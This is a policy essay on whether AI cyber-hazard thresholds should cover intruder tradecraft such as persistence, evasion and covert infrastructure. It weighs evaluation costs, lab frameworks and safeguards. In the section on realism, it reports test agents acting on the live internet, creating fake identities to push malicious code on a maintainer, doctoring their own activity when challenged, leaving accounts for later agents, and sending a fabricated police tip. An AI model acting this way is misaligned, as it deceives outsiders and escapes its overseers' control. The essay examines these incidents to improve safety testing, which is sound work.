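The experts are also scarce. DOT&E warned that its red teams were short of staff and money, had lost many of their experienced operators, and couldn't match private-sector pay. An AI developer that wanted to test tradecraft would compete for the same small group of people. Human testers need some of the same tradecraft as an intruder, even when they have permission to attack the network. DOT&E was paying for a command-and-control framework and for a way to change the signatures of its teams' tools so that virus scanners would miss them.

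### When realism reaches outsiders

A ministry that agrees to be the target of a test can consent only on its own behalf. Testing covert infrastructure would require a model to open hosting accounts under false names, register domains and pass identity checks, which would mean deceiving companies that had not agreed to take part. Testers could get permission from a hosting company's managers without telling the staff who approve accounts, much as red teams do with defenders, but they would have to negotiate this with every company the model might choose. They could instead simulate the company, but the model might then succeed only because the simulated clerk was easy to deceive.

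In July 2026 AISI learned by accident that agents tested without such limits can act outside the simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted simulated attacks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

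In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another identity. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public opened the suspect code in an isolated environment, which also helped to limit the damage. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

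One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The incident is unusually direct evidence that a model will invent people and preserve infrastructure when this seems useful, but because the deception failed, it is poor evidence that the model does this well. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was acting in the real world.

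AISI noticed the activity because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. It stopped the runs within about an hour, but its monitoring wasn't designed to follow the evaluation in real time. AISI now plans live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and checks that each task has an intended solution, since a faulty prompt had led the agent in several runs to believe there was none. These measures make a realistic test more expensive, and the limits on access also make it less realistic. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This protected outsiders but ruled out any test of renting a server.

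Developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of a security company, explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were offline. A malicious software package from the tests ended up on 15 outside systems. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

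Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. Testers don't always find out quickly. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia.

AISI has also tried simulating the outside world completely. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an evaluation in which other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra couldn't reach any real project. Astra submitted malicious code to simulated projects, invented people to deceive their maintainers, and sometimes made useful contributions first to win trust. This happened in 60 of 499 samples (12 per cent) when AISI gave no instruction about internet use,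 and in 2 of 500 when AISI prohibited it.

The Next Web later reported a rate of 29.2 per cent for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the 12 per cent shouldn't be taken as a general rate. These figures measure how often a model exceeds its instructions, so a model with a rate of zero might be just as good at creating false identities when asked.

Simulation creates a further difficulty, because Astra often recognised that the environment might not be real, sometimes by spotting mistakes in it. It may have behaved more recklessly as a result. In a test of caution, the same suspicion could instead make it more careful than it would otherwise be. More convincing simulations would help, but they take more work, and testers can't easily tell when they are convincing enough.

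### Cheaper substitutes

Testers can learn something by testing each skill separately. The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB), an early attempt from 2024, matched 15 small challenges to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This makes it harder to overlook a whole tactic. But each tactic contains many techniques, and solving one persistence challenge shows only that a model can use one of them once. Failure is better evidence, provided testers have made serious attempts to get the model's best performance, because an intruder who can't create a lasting account can't keep one for eight months.

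MITRE's OCCULT has multiple-choice questions about attackers' methods as well as a cyber range. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, answered more than 90 per cent of the questions correctly. This is good evidence of knowledge, which might be enough to help an inexperienced team, but it doesn't show that the model would know when to leave a backdoor alone.

The most informative short tasks would start in the middle of an operation. Testers could give a model the team's notes from month four, tell it that the laptops are gone and the analyst is asking questions, and see what it does over the next day. This would avoid the long wait and still test a decision the operation depends on. AISI plans something slightly similar for Zero Energy, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it. Testers would still have to write a believable history, and the model wouldn't face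 the consequences of its own earlier mistakes.

Expert review costs less than a long test and can reveal details that a score doesn't capture. AISI's specialists examined the Zero Energy runs and found that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and repaired their own tools in ways none had shown on earlier ranges. Experts could similarly find mistakes in a transcript, such as reused names or careless logins, and judge how serious they might be. They are less dependable at predicting how well a model will perform, as AISI's forecast for Zero Energy showed.

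Misuse reports describe attacks that someone else has already paid for, on real networks with real defenders and hosting companies. They can show that criminals or spies use AI for a task, and sometimes how much work it saved. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that CISA had responded to numerous US incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, tools that let AI agents carry out much of an intrusion. For now, these tools sacrifice stealth for speed, and Irish officials expect them to run into decoys.

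CISA's count is useful evidence about the attacks defenders are seeing, but it might never include a group that used the same tools slowly, during office hours, against a single ministry.

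## Should AI help with tradecraft count as a hazard?

A skill can be dangerous even if nobody can afford to test it properly, so the cost of testing doesn't settle whether a definition of AI cyber hazard should mention tradecraft. The case for including it has five premises:

1. Some severe harms require long, hidden access.
2. Tradecraft is scarce among the people who would cause those harms.
3. AI can supply a meaningful part of it.
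4. Existing thresholds don't already capture this.
5. Developers could consistently apply a definition that names tradecraft.

Each premise holds for only some harms, some intruders or some parts of tradecraft, so together they support a narrower definition than the word "tradecraft" suggests.

### Harms that take months and harms that take hours

Some criminals steal enormous amounts of data without staying long or hiding well. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several clusters of operators it suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. In one breach of a software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they started with one stolen developer token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. One suspected affiliate broke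 into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. It also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

The operators carried out the thefts despite security discipline that Anthropic calls "mixed". One French speaker exposed the address of a server used in the operation, several Telegram bot tokens and a proxy with its password written into it. The same person registered a web address that impersonated the French national police, apparently as branding for a shop selling stolen card data.

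The survival formula shows why carelessness did them so little harm. Extortionists need to hide only until they have the data, and an intruder with a 20 per cent chance of discovery each day has an 89 per cent chance of lasting twelve hours, but almost no chance of lasting eight months.

GTG-50014 used some tradecraft. The operators created new credentials and backdoors that would still work after a victim changed its passwords, and they used one victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. But the fastest thefts were over before persistence could have mattered much.

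The case doesn't show that the worst harms can happen without tradecraft, because Anthropic gives no total for the losses and describes nothing close to the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Better evidence comes from *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The catastrophic precedents it cites include NotPetya and the Morris Worm, both self-spreading programs. Such a program doesn't need to stay hidden for months after its release, because it only has to spread faster than defenders can contain it for a matter of hours.

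Attackers need long, hidden access when the harm depends on the victim's ignorance, or on the access still working at a later date. The trade ministry would change its negotiating position if it knew the other side was reading its papers. Volt Typhoon's access to American utilities is useful for sabotage only if it works on the day a crisis begins, and nobody knows that date in advance. Continuing espionage and positioning for sabotage therefore need tradecraft. Ransomware, fraud and bulk theft of records mostly don't, though tradecraft can make them more profitable. Stealing one archive in a single night is an intermediate case, because the thieves don't need persistence but may still need the theft to go unnoticed.

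A definition based on severe harm fits espionage poorly, even though espionage has the clearest need for tradecraft. OpenAI lists espionage among the effects of the campaigns it worries about, but few cases would meet the company's numerical standard. Positioning for sabotage fits such a definition much better and also depends on tradecraft, since it requires years of concealment and could end with a region losing its electricity or water.

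### The weakest link in the chain

AI help with tradecraft matters most if tradecraft is what an intruder lacks. As an invented example, suppose the ministry team has a 0.9 chance of getting in, a 0.2 chance of then keeping access for as long as it needs, and a 0.3 chance of then taking the papers unnoticed. The chance that the whole operation succeeds is the product of these numbers, 0.054.

| Change | Getting in | Keeping access | Unnoticed theft | Whole operation |
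|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.4% |
| Perfect entry | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6.0% |
| Three times the chance of keeping access | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 16.2% |

This team can already get in nine times out of ten, so even a perfect exploit-writer would multiply its chance of success by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Better persistence could multiply that chance by up to five.

If the team instead had a 0.1 chance of getting in and a 0.9 chance of staying, the conclusion would reverse, and it should ask the model for exploits. That may have been the more common situation before AI, since the Google experts consulted by Rodriguez and colleagues identified preparing the weapon as a bottleneck far more often than installing a backdoor or controlling it. But models like Astra have made exploits much easier to produce. As the chance of getting in approaches 1, success depends more on the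 other steps, so tradecraft may become the scarce skill even if it wasn't before.

The calculation also assumes that better entry doesn't help with the later stages. Suppose half of the team's failures to keep access come from routine changes, such as new laptops, and half from discovery. A team that can break back in whenever it likes can recover from the routine changes. Its chance of keeping access could then rise from 0.2 to as much as 0.6, and its overall chance to 18 per cent. This is technically a series of new intrusions rather than persistence, but the team still gets the papers. The real gain would be smaller, because every new break-in gives the analyst another chance to notice. Still, a model that is very good at exploitation can replace some tradecraft.

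Intruders can also make up for a low success rate by attacking more targets. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, a gang needs about 42 targets if each attempt has a 5.4 per cent chance of succeeding, and about 13 if the chance is 16.2 per cent. AI can make it practical to attack the larger number. Anthropic reports that GTG-50020, the criminal who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days by repeating one method with small changes.

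The ministry team has less room to do this, because only a few organisations have the papers it wants. Besides the ministry, an embassy, a law firm and a consultancy might hold copies. With five such targets and an independent 5.4 per cent chance of success at each, the team would have a 24 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a law firm that catches an intruder may well warn its client. Making more attempts is therefore a poor substitute for tradecraft when a government wants a particular secret, though it works well for a gang that will rob anyone.

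Intruders with money can also buy servers, tools or working passwords instead of relying on a model to supply them. Criminals resell access to networks they have broken into, and contractors run relay networks for state groups. Anybody can download PentAGI, a framework that reproduces much of what earlier AI-assisted attackers had to build.

Judgement is harder to buy. The team can't order a program that detects when an analyst is suspicious and then leaves the backdoor alone for three weeks. It would have to hire an experienced person, who might be expensive or untrustworthy, and investigators could later learn about the team from each supplier. The scarcity premise is therefore weak for covert infrastructure and stronger for persistence and operational security. It applies best to intruders who have a specific target and few skilled people.

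### What AI adds at each stage

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), a group led by the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, tried to estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. They built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the dollar damage from a successful attack.

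To estimate the chance of success, they divide an attack into MITRE's tactics and multiply, much as in the example above:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

s₁ is success at the first tactic, s₂ is success at the second, and so on. B is the AI's score on a benchmark. In the formula, the chance of succeeding at each tactic depends on success at the previous one and on how capable the AI is.

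In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. It helped most with Execution (running the attacker's code), Impact (the damage itself) and Initial Access. It helped less with the other eleven tactics, including Persistence, Defense Evasion, and Command and Control. At face value, this is evidence that AI mainly helps with things other than tradecraft.

But the modelling choices make the effect of tradecraft hard to see. Murray and colleagues sometimes left out Defense Evasion or gave it a 100 per cent chance of success, because their estimates for other tactics already accounted for evasion. If a model were excellent at getting malicious code past a monitor, the benefit might therefore appear under Execution. They sometimes treated Resource Development the same way, reasoning that an attacker who can't get a server never starts, which lowers the number of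 attempts rather than their chance of success.

The formula also treats every tactic it includes as essential. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out tactics that improve an attacker's odds without being necessary. Much of operational security is like that. For example, the ministry team can reuse an old account name and still get the papers if nobody looks it up.

The inputs have a similar bias. Murray and colleagues measured AI capability with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, in which models try to find, exploit or patch 40 real vulnerabilities. The researchers then needed guesses about what scores on those tasks implied for other abilities, such as keeping access to a network. Nine human experts made these estimates for one of the nine risk models, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet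 4.5 simulate five experts, and one human checked its answers for implausible values. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The ranking of tactics deserves the same caution, because it mostly reflects where human or simulated experts expect an AI that scores well on these benchmarks to be useful.

Tests that bear more directly on tradecraft have had mixed results. Rodriguez and colleagues thought their 2025 results suggested "moderate effectiveness" in helping attackers keep access undetected. OpenAI's models have since stayed at around 50 per cent on Irregular's evasion tasks. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) add that no current benchmark tries to measure some of what military operators need, including weighing results against the risk of attribution, managing operational security over a long campaign,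 and judging when using a tool would expose it.

Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the US Army's cyber research institute at West Point, doubt that agents are ready for sophisticated operations. Part of their evidence, GPT-5.2-Codex's failure to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, is out of date because newer models have since completed AISI's hardest range. Their point about consistency is stronger. A live operation often allows only one attempt at a stage, while AI agents have tended to need several, and AISI's range had no analysts to respond to a failed attempt.

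A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that AI help with tradecraft makes little difference, because the intelligence services that need tradecraft already have it and the criminals who lack it can make money without it. This is a serious objection, and GTG-20006 and GTG-50014 fit it quite well.

However, skilled teams are also short of labour. If AI takes over the routine work, a service with enough experienced operators to watch one ministry might be able to watch five. Less experienced governments, private contractors and political activists fall between the best services and ordinary criminals. GTG-50029, for example, the lone hacktivist who tampered with a victim's backups, wanted lasting access and had no team to provide it. Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently helps either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more, but their estimates are too uncertain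 to settle the matter.

There is fairly good evidence that AI helps with routine upkeep, such as renewing access and rebuilding detected malware. The evidence is weak that it helps with the judgement a long operation needs when problems arise, and weaker still that it helps with attribution avoidance. A developer could reasonably define the hazard before a model can do all of this, because thresholds are supposed to be set before models reach them. OpenAI, for example, published its current conditions for the Critical level about 16 months before it decided that a model met them.

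### What existing thresholds leave out

The Frontier Model Forum reports an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out an attack from start to finish by itself. Nearly every member company also treats the discovery of zero-days as an important marker.

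The report compares the wording of six companies' thresholds as of January 2026. Only Anthropic's mentions hiding, with examples that include "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". Amazon's covers finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities. One of Meta's covers the automated, end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network, which a model might achieve on its first day inside the network. Google DeepMind's covers any help with high-impact attacks that adds enough expected harm at a severe scale, so it could include tradecraft without naming it.

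Google DeepMind's wording suggests a good argument against changing anything. If a threshold already covers every kind of help that causes enough harm, listing particular skills adds nothing and might lead developers to ignore the ones left out.

But developers still need evidence that a model has reached a broad threshold, and their tests are much narrower than the threshold's wording. The Frontier Model Forum suggests five tasks as strong indicators: planning an attack, discovering zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges and autonomously attacking a hardened target. The list doesn't include persistence, covert infrastructure or attribution avoidance, though the Forum says elsewhere in the report that cyber ranges can test whether an agent remains hidden. A developer could still collect strong results on all five tasks and learn almost nothing about whether its model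 could help the ministry team survive the laptop replacement.

Tradecraft also matters most to highly skilled, well-resourced groups. According to the report, frameworks generally don't discuss thresholds for these groups, although they may be able to cause the greatest harm. As possible reasons, it suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first and may be "more attentive to international norms and values". The first reason is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with Volt Typhoon's years inside American utilities. Microsoft's highest level is a partial exception, since it includes helping an expert, well-funded attacker use new and effective strategies against hardened targets.

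The premise is therefore truer of the evidence developers collect than of the words they use. Adding "stealth" to a threshold would achieve little if the developer kept running the same tests.

### Four requests that look alike

Journalists, novelists and security testers have legitimate reasons to ask for help with hiding. The Frontier Model Forum says malicious intent is very difficult to detect in cybersecurity. It suggests looking at who is asking, what kind of target is involved, and whether the help would get an attacker past a critical bottleneck.

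This is less of a problem for a threshold than for safeguards. A threshold concerns what a model can do for anyone who has full use of it, so a particular user's motives don't matter. A safeguard has to allow or block a particular request, and that decision depends heavily on context, as four examples show.

An electricity company might hire a red team to imitate a known group, Volt Typhoon. The testers ask a model how to use stolen passwords for a month without alerting the company's analysts. The real group would want the same advice, but the testers have the owner's permission, which should specify the systems, methods and dates. Rodriguez and colleagues want their research to support this kind of exercise, known as adversary emulation, so a definition that banned it would weaken defenders.

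A developer can check a tester's identity more easily than whether the target has authorised the test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can fake credentials or change jobs, and that smaller organisations may not have the resources to pass strict vetting. A real tester with a verified account could attack a company that never agreed to a test. For the riskiest help, a developer could ask for evidence of the contract and limit the agent to the addresses the contract covers.

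A journalist protecting a source asks how to receive documents without creating records that identify the sender, and how to remove identifying details before publication. This is operational security, and the ministry team could use some of the same advice, but she isn't trying to enter a system or remain in one. The source may have taken the documents without permission, which might matter to a court, but helping her receive them safely is different from helping someone break in. The developer should answer without requiring her to verify her identity, because a record linking her to the request could endanger the source. An intruder who poses as a journalist will get general privacy advice, most of which he could find elsewhere.

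An intruder might ask why his tool was detected, and a programmer whose harmless installer keeps setting off virus scanners might ask the same question. An explanation could help both of them. Their first messages may look the same, but their next requests probably won't. The programmer can ask the security company to correct its mistake, whereas the intruder wants a version that the scanner will miss, and another when that one fails. A victim's name or a list of stolen passwords elsewhere in the session would remove most of the doubt. The AI developer therefore has to judge the sequence of requests, as OpenAI tries to do when it adds up an account's risk over time.

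A novelist publishing under a pseudonym might ask an AI to make her chapters sound unlike her earlier books. A ransomware gang could use the same help to make its ransom note resemble another gang's, but most people who want to change their prose have nothing to do with computer intrusion. The request should count as a cyber hazard only if something connects it to an intrusion. This rule will miss some cases because a careful intruder won't mention the connection, but blocking everyone who wants to write differently would be much worse.

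These examples suggest that a workable definition could cover help with *keeping or concealing access to a computer system without its owner's permission*. That would include the intruder and exclude the journalist and the novelist. The red team would be exempt because it has permission, even if it uses the same methods as the intruder. Developers would still make mistakes when they can't see the context, but they would at least be looking for the same facts.

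A threshold has a different consistency problem, because it must be set at a particular amount of help. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several existing thresholds use words such as "significant" without defining them, and that companies don't agree on what counts as best-practice security. Since other thresholds are also vague, vagueness is a poor reason to exclude tradecraft in particular.

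Choosing a baseline is harder. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described baselining as an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry. A tester can at least check whether an exploit works, but the same tradecraft advice might help a mediocre team enormously and the BRICKSTORM intruders not at all. A usable threshold would have to specify the kind of team, the kind of target and how long the intrusion lasts.

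### Four ways to write the definition

A framework could account for tradecraft in at least four ways. The table applies each to two models. One is much like Astra, with perfect or nearly perfect exploitation scores and about 50 per cent on evasion. The other is the hypothetical adviser from the discussion of OpenAI's thresholds, which can't find new flaws but can teach a mediocre team to stay hidden.

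| Form | Rule | Effect on the model with strong exploitation and 50% evasion | Would it catch the adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate category | Tradecraft has its own tests and levels | Same rating for exploitation, plus a second rating that current tests can't determine | Yes, if the tests measure help to people |
| Required element | A model reaches the end-to-end threshold only if it can also stay hidden | Might miss that threshold, so its safeguards would depend on the exploitation route | No |
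| Aggravating factor | Strong tradecraft can raise a rating or tighten safeguards, but weak tradecraft can't lower them | None, if exploitation has already put it at the top level | Only if the factor can raise a model that is below every threshold |
| Rule for safeguards only | Once a model is under restrictions, they also cover help with hiding an intrusion | Same rating, but fewer kinds of help for unvetted users | No |

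Requiring tradecraft is the riskiest choice, even though it would describe a long attack most realistically. Under OpenAI's current wording, the requirement wouldn't have changed Astra's rating, because the zero-day route alone is enough for Critical. If OpenAI had required tradecraft for every route, a model that could break into hardened systems might have been rated below Critical because it was only average at hiding.

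GPT-5.3-Codex might likewise not have been rated High, because its weak evasion results would have counted against that rating. Developers would also have an incentive to put less effort into eliciting a model's best performance on evasion, since a poor score would make release easier.

A separate category avoids this problem and is the only form that would reliably cover the adviser. But a developer couldn't tell how to rate Astra from a score of 50 per cent on evasion, and realistic tests of the other skills would be very expensive. The developer might then publish a low or provisional tradecraft rating that readers mistake for evidence of safety.

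An aggravating factor needs less precise evidence. Suppose a model has reached High but not Critical, and expert reviewers find that it can keep a foothold through a realistic clean-up. The developer could apply some of the stricter safeguards without working out exactly how long the foothold would last at a ministry. For Astra, the factor would not have changed the rating, and the flat evasion scores gave OpenAI no new reason to tighten safeguards.

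The safeguards rule would have made the most practical difference to Astra. OpenAI's rules already disallowed malware and restricted some evasion work, so the rule would mostly have added limits on help with infrastructure and advice to human operators. A user who was plainly maintaining unauthorised access to a system would no longer get help inventing a respectable customer identity to give a hosting company, or deciding which spare backdoor to leave unused. Vetted testers could still get such help for systems they had permission to attack. The rule would miss users who revealed nothing about their purpose, and it would sometimes hinder honest users.

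Developers could adopt the safeguards rule and the aggravating factor together without waiting for an eight-month test. Under either, a model skilled at breaking in would not be rated lower for being poor at hiding. Neither would cover the adviser if it fell below every existing threshold. To cover it, a framework would need a separate criterion, sufficient by itself for a High rating, for models that substantially extend how long a moderately skilled team can keep hidden access to a well-defended network. This criterion would be hard to test at first, but a developer could publish it before such a model exists and use expert review until better tests are available.
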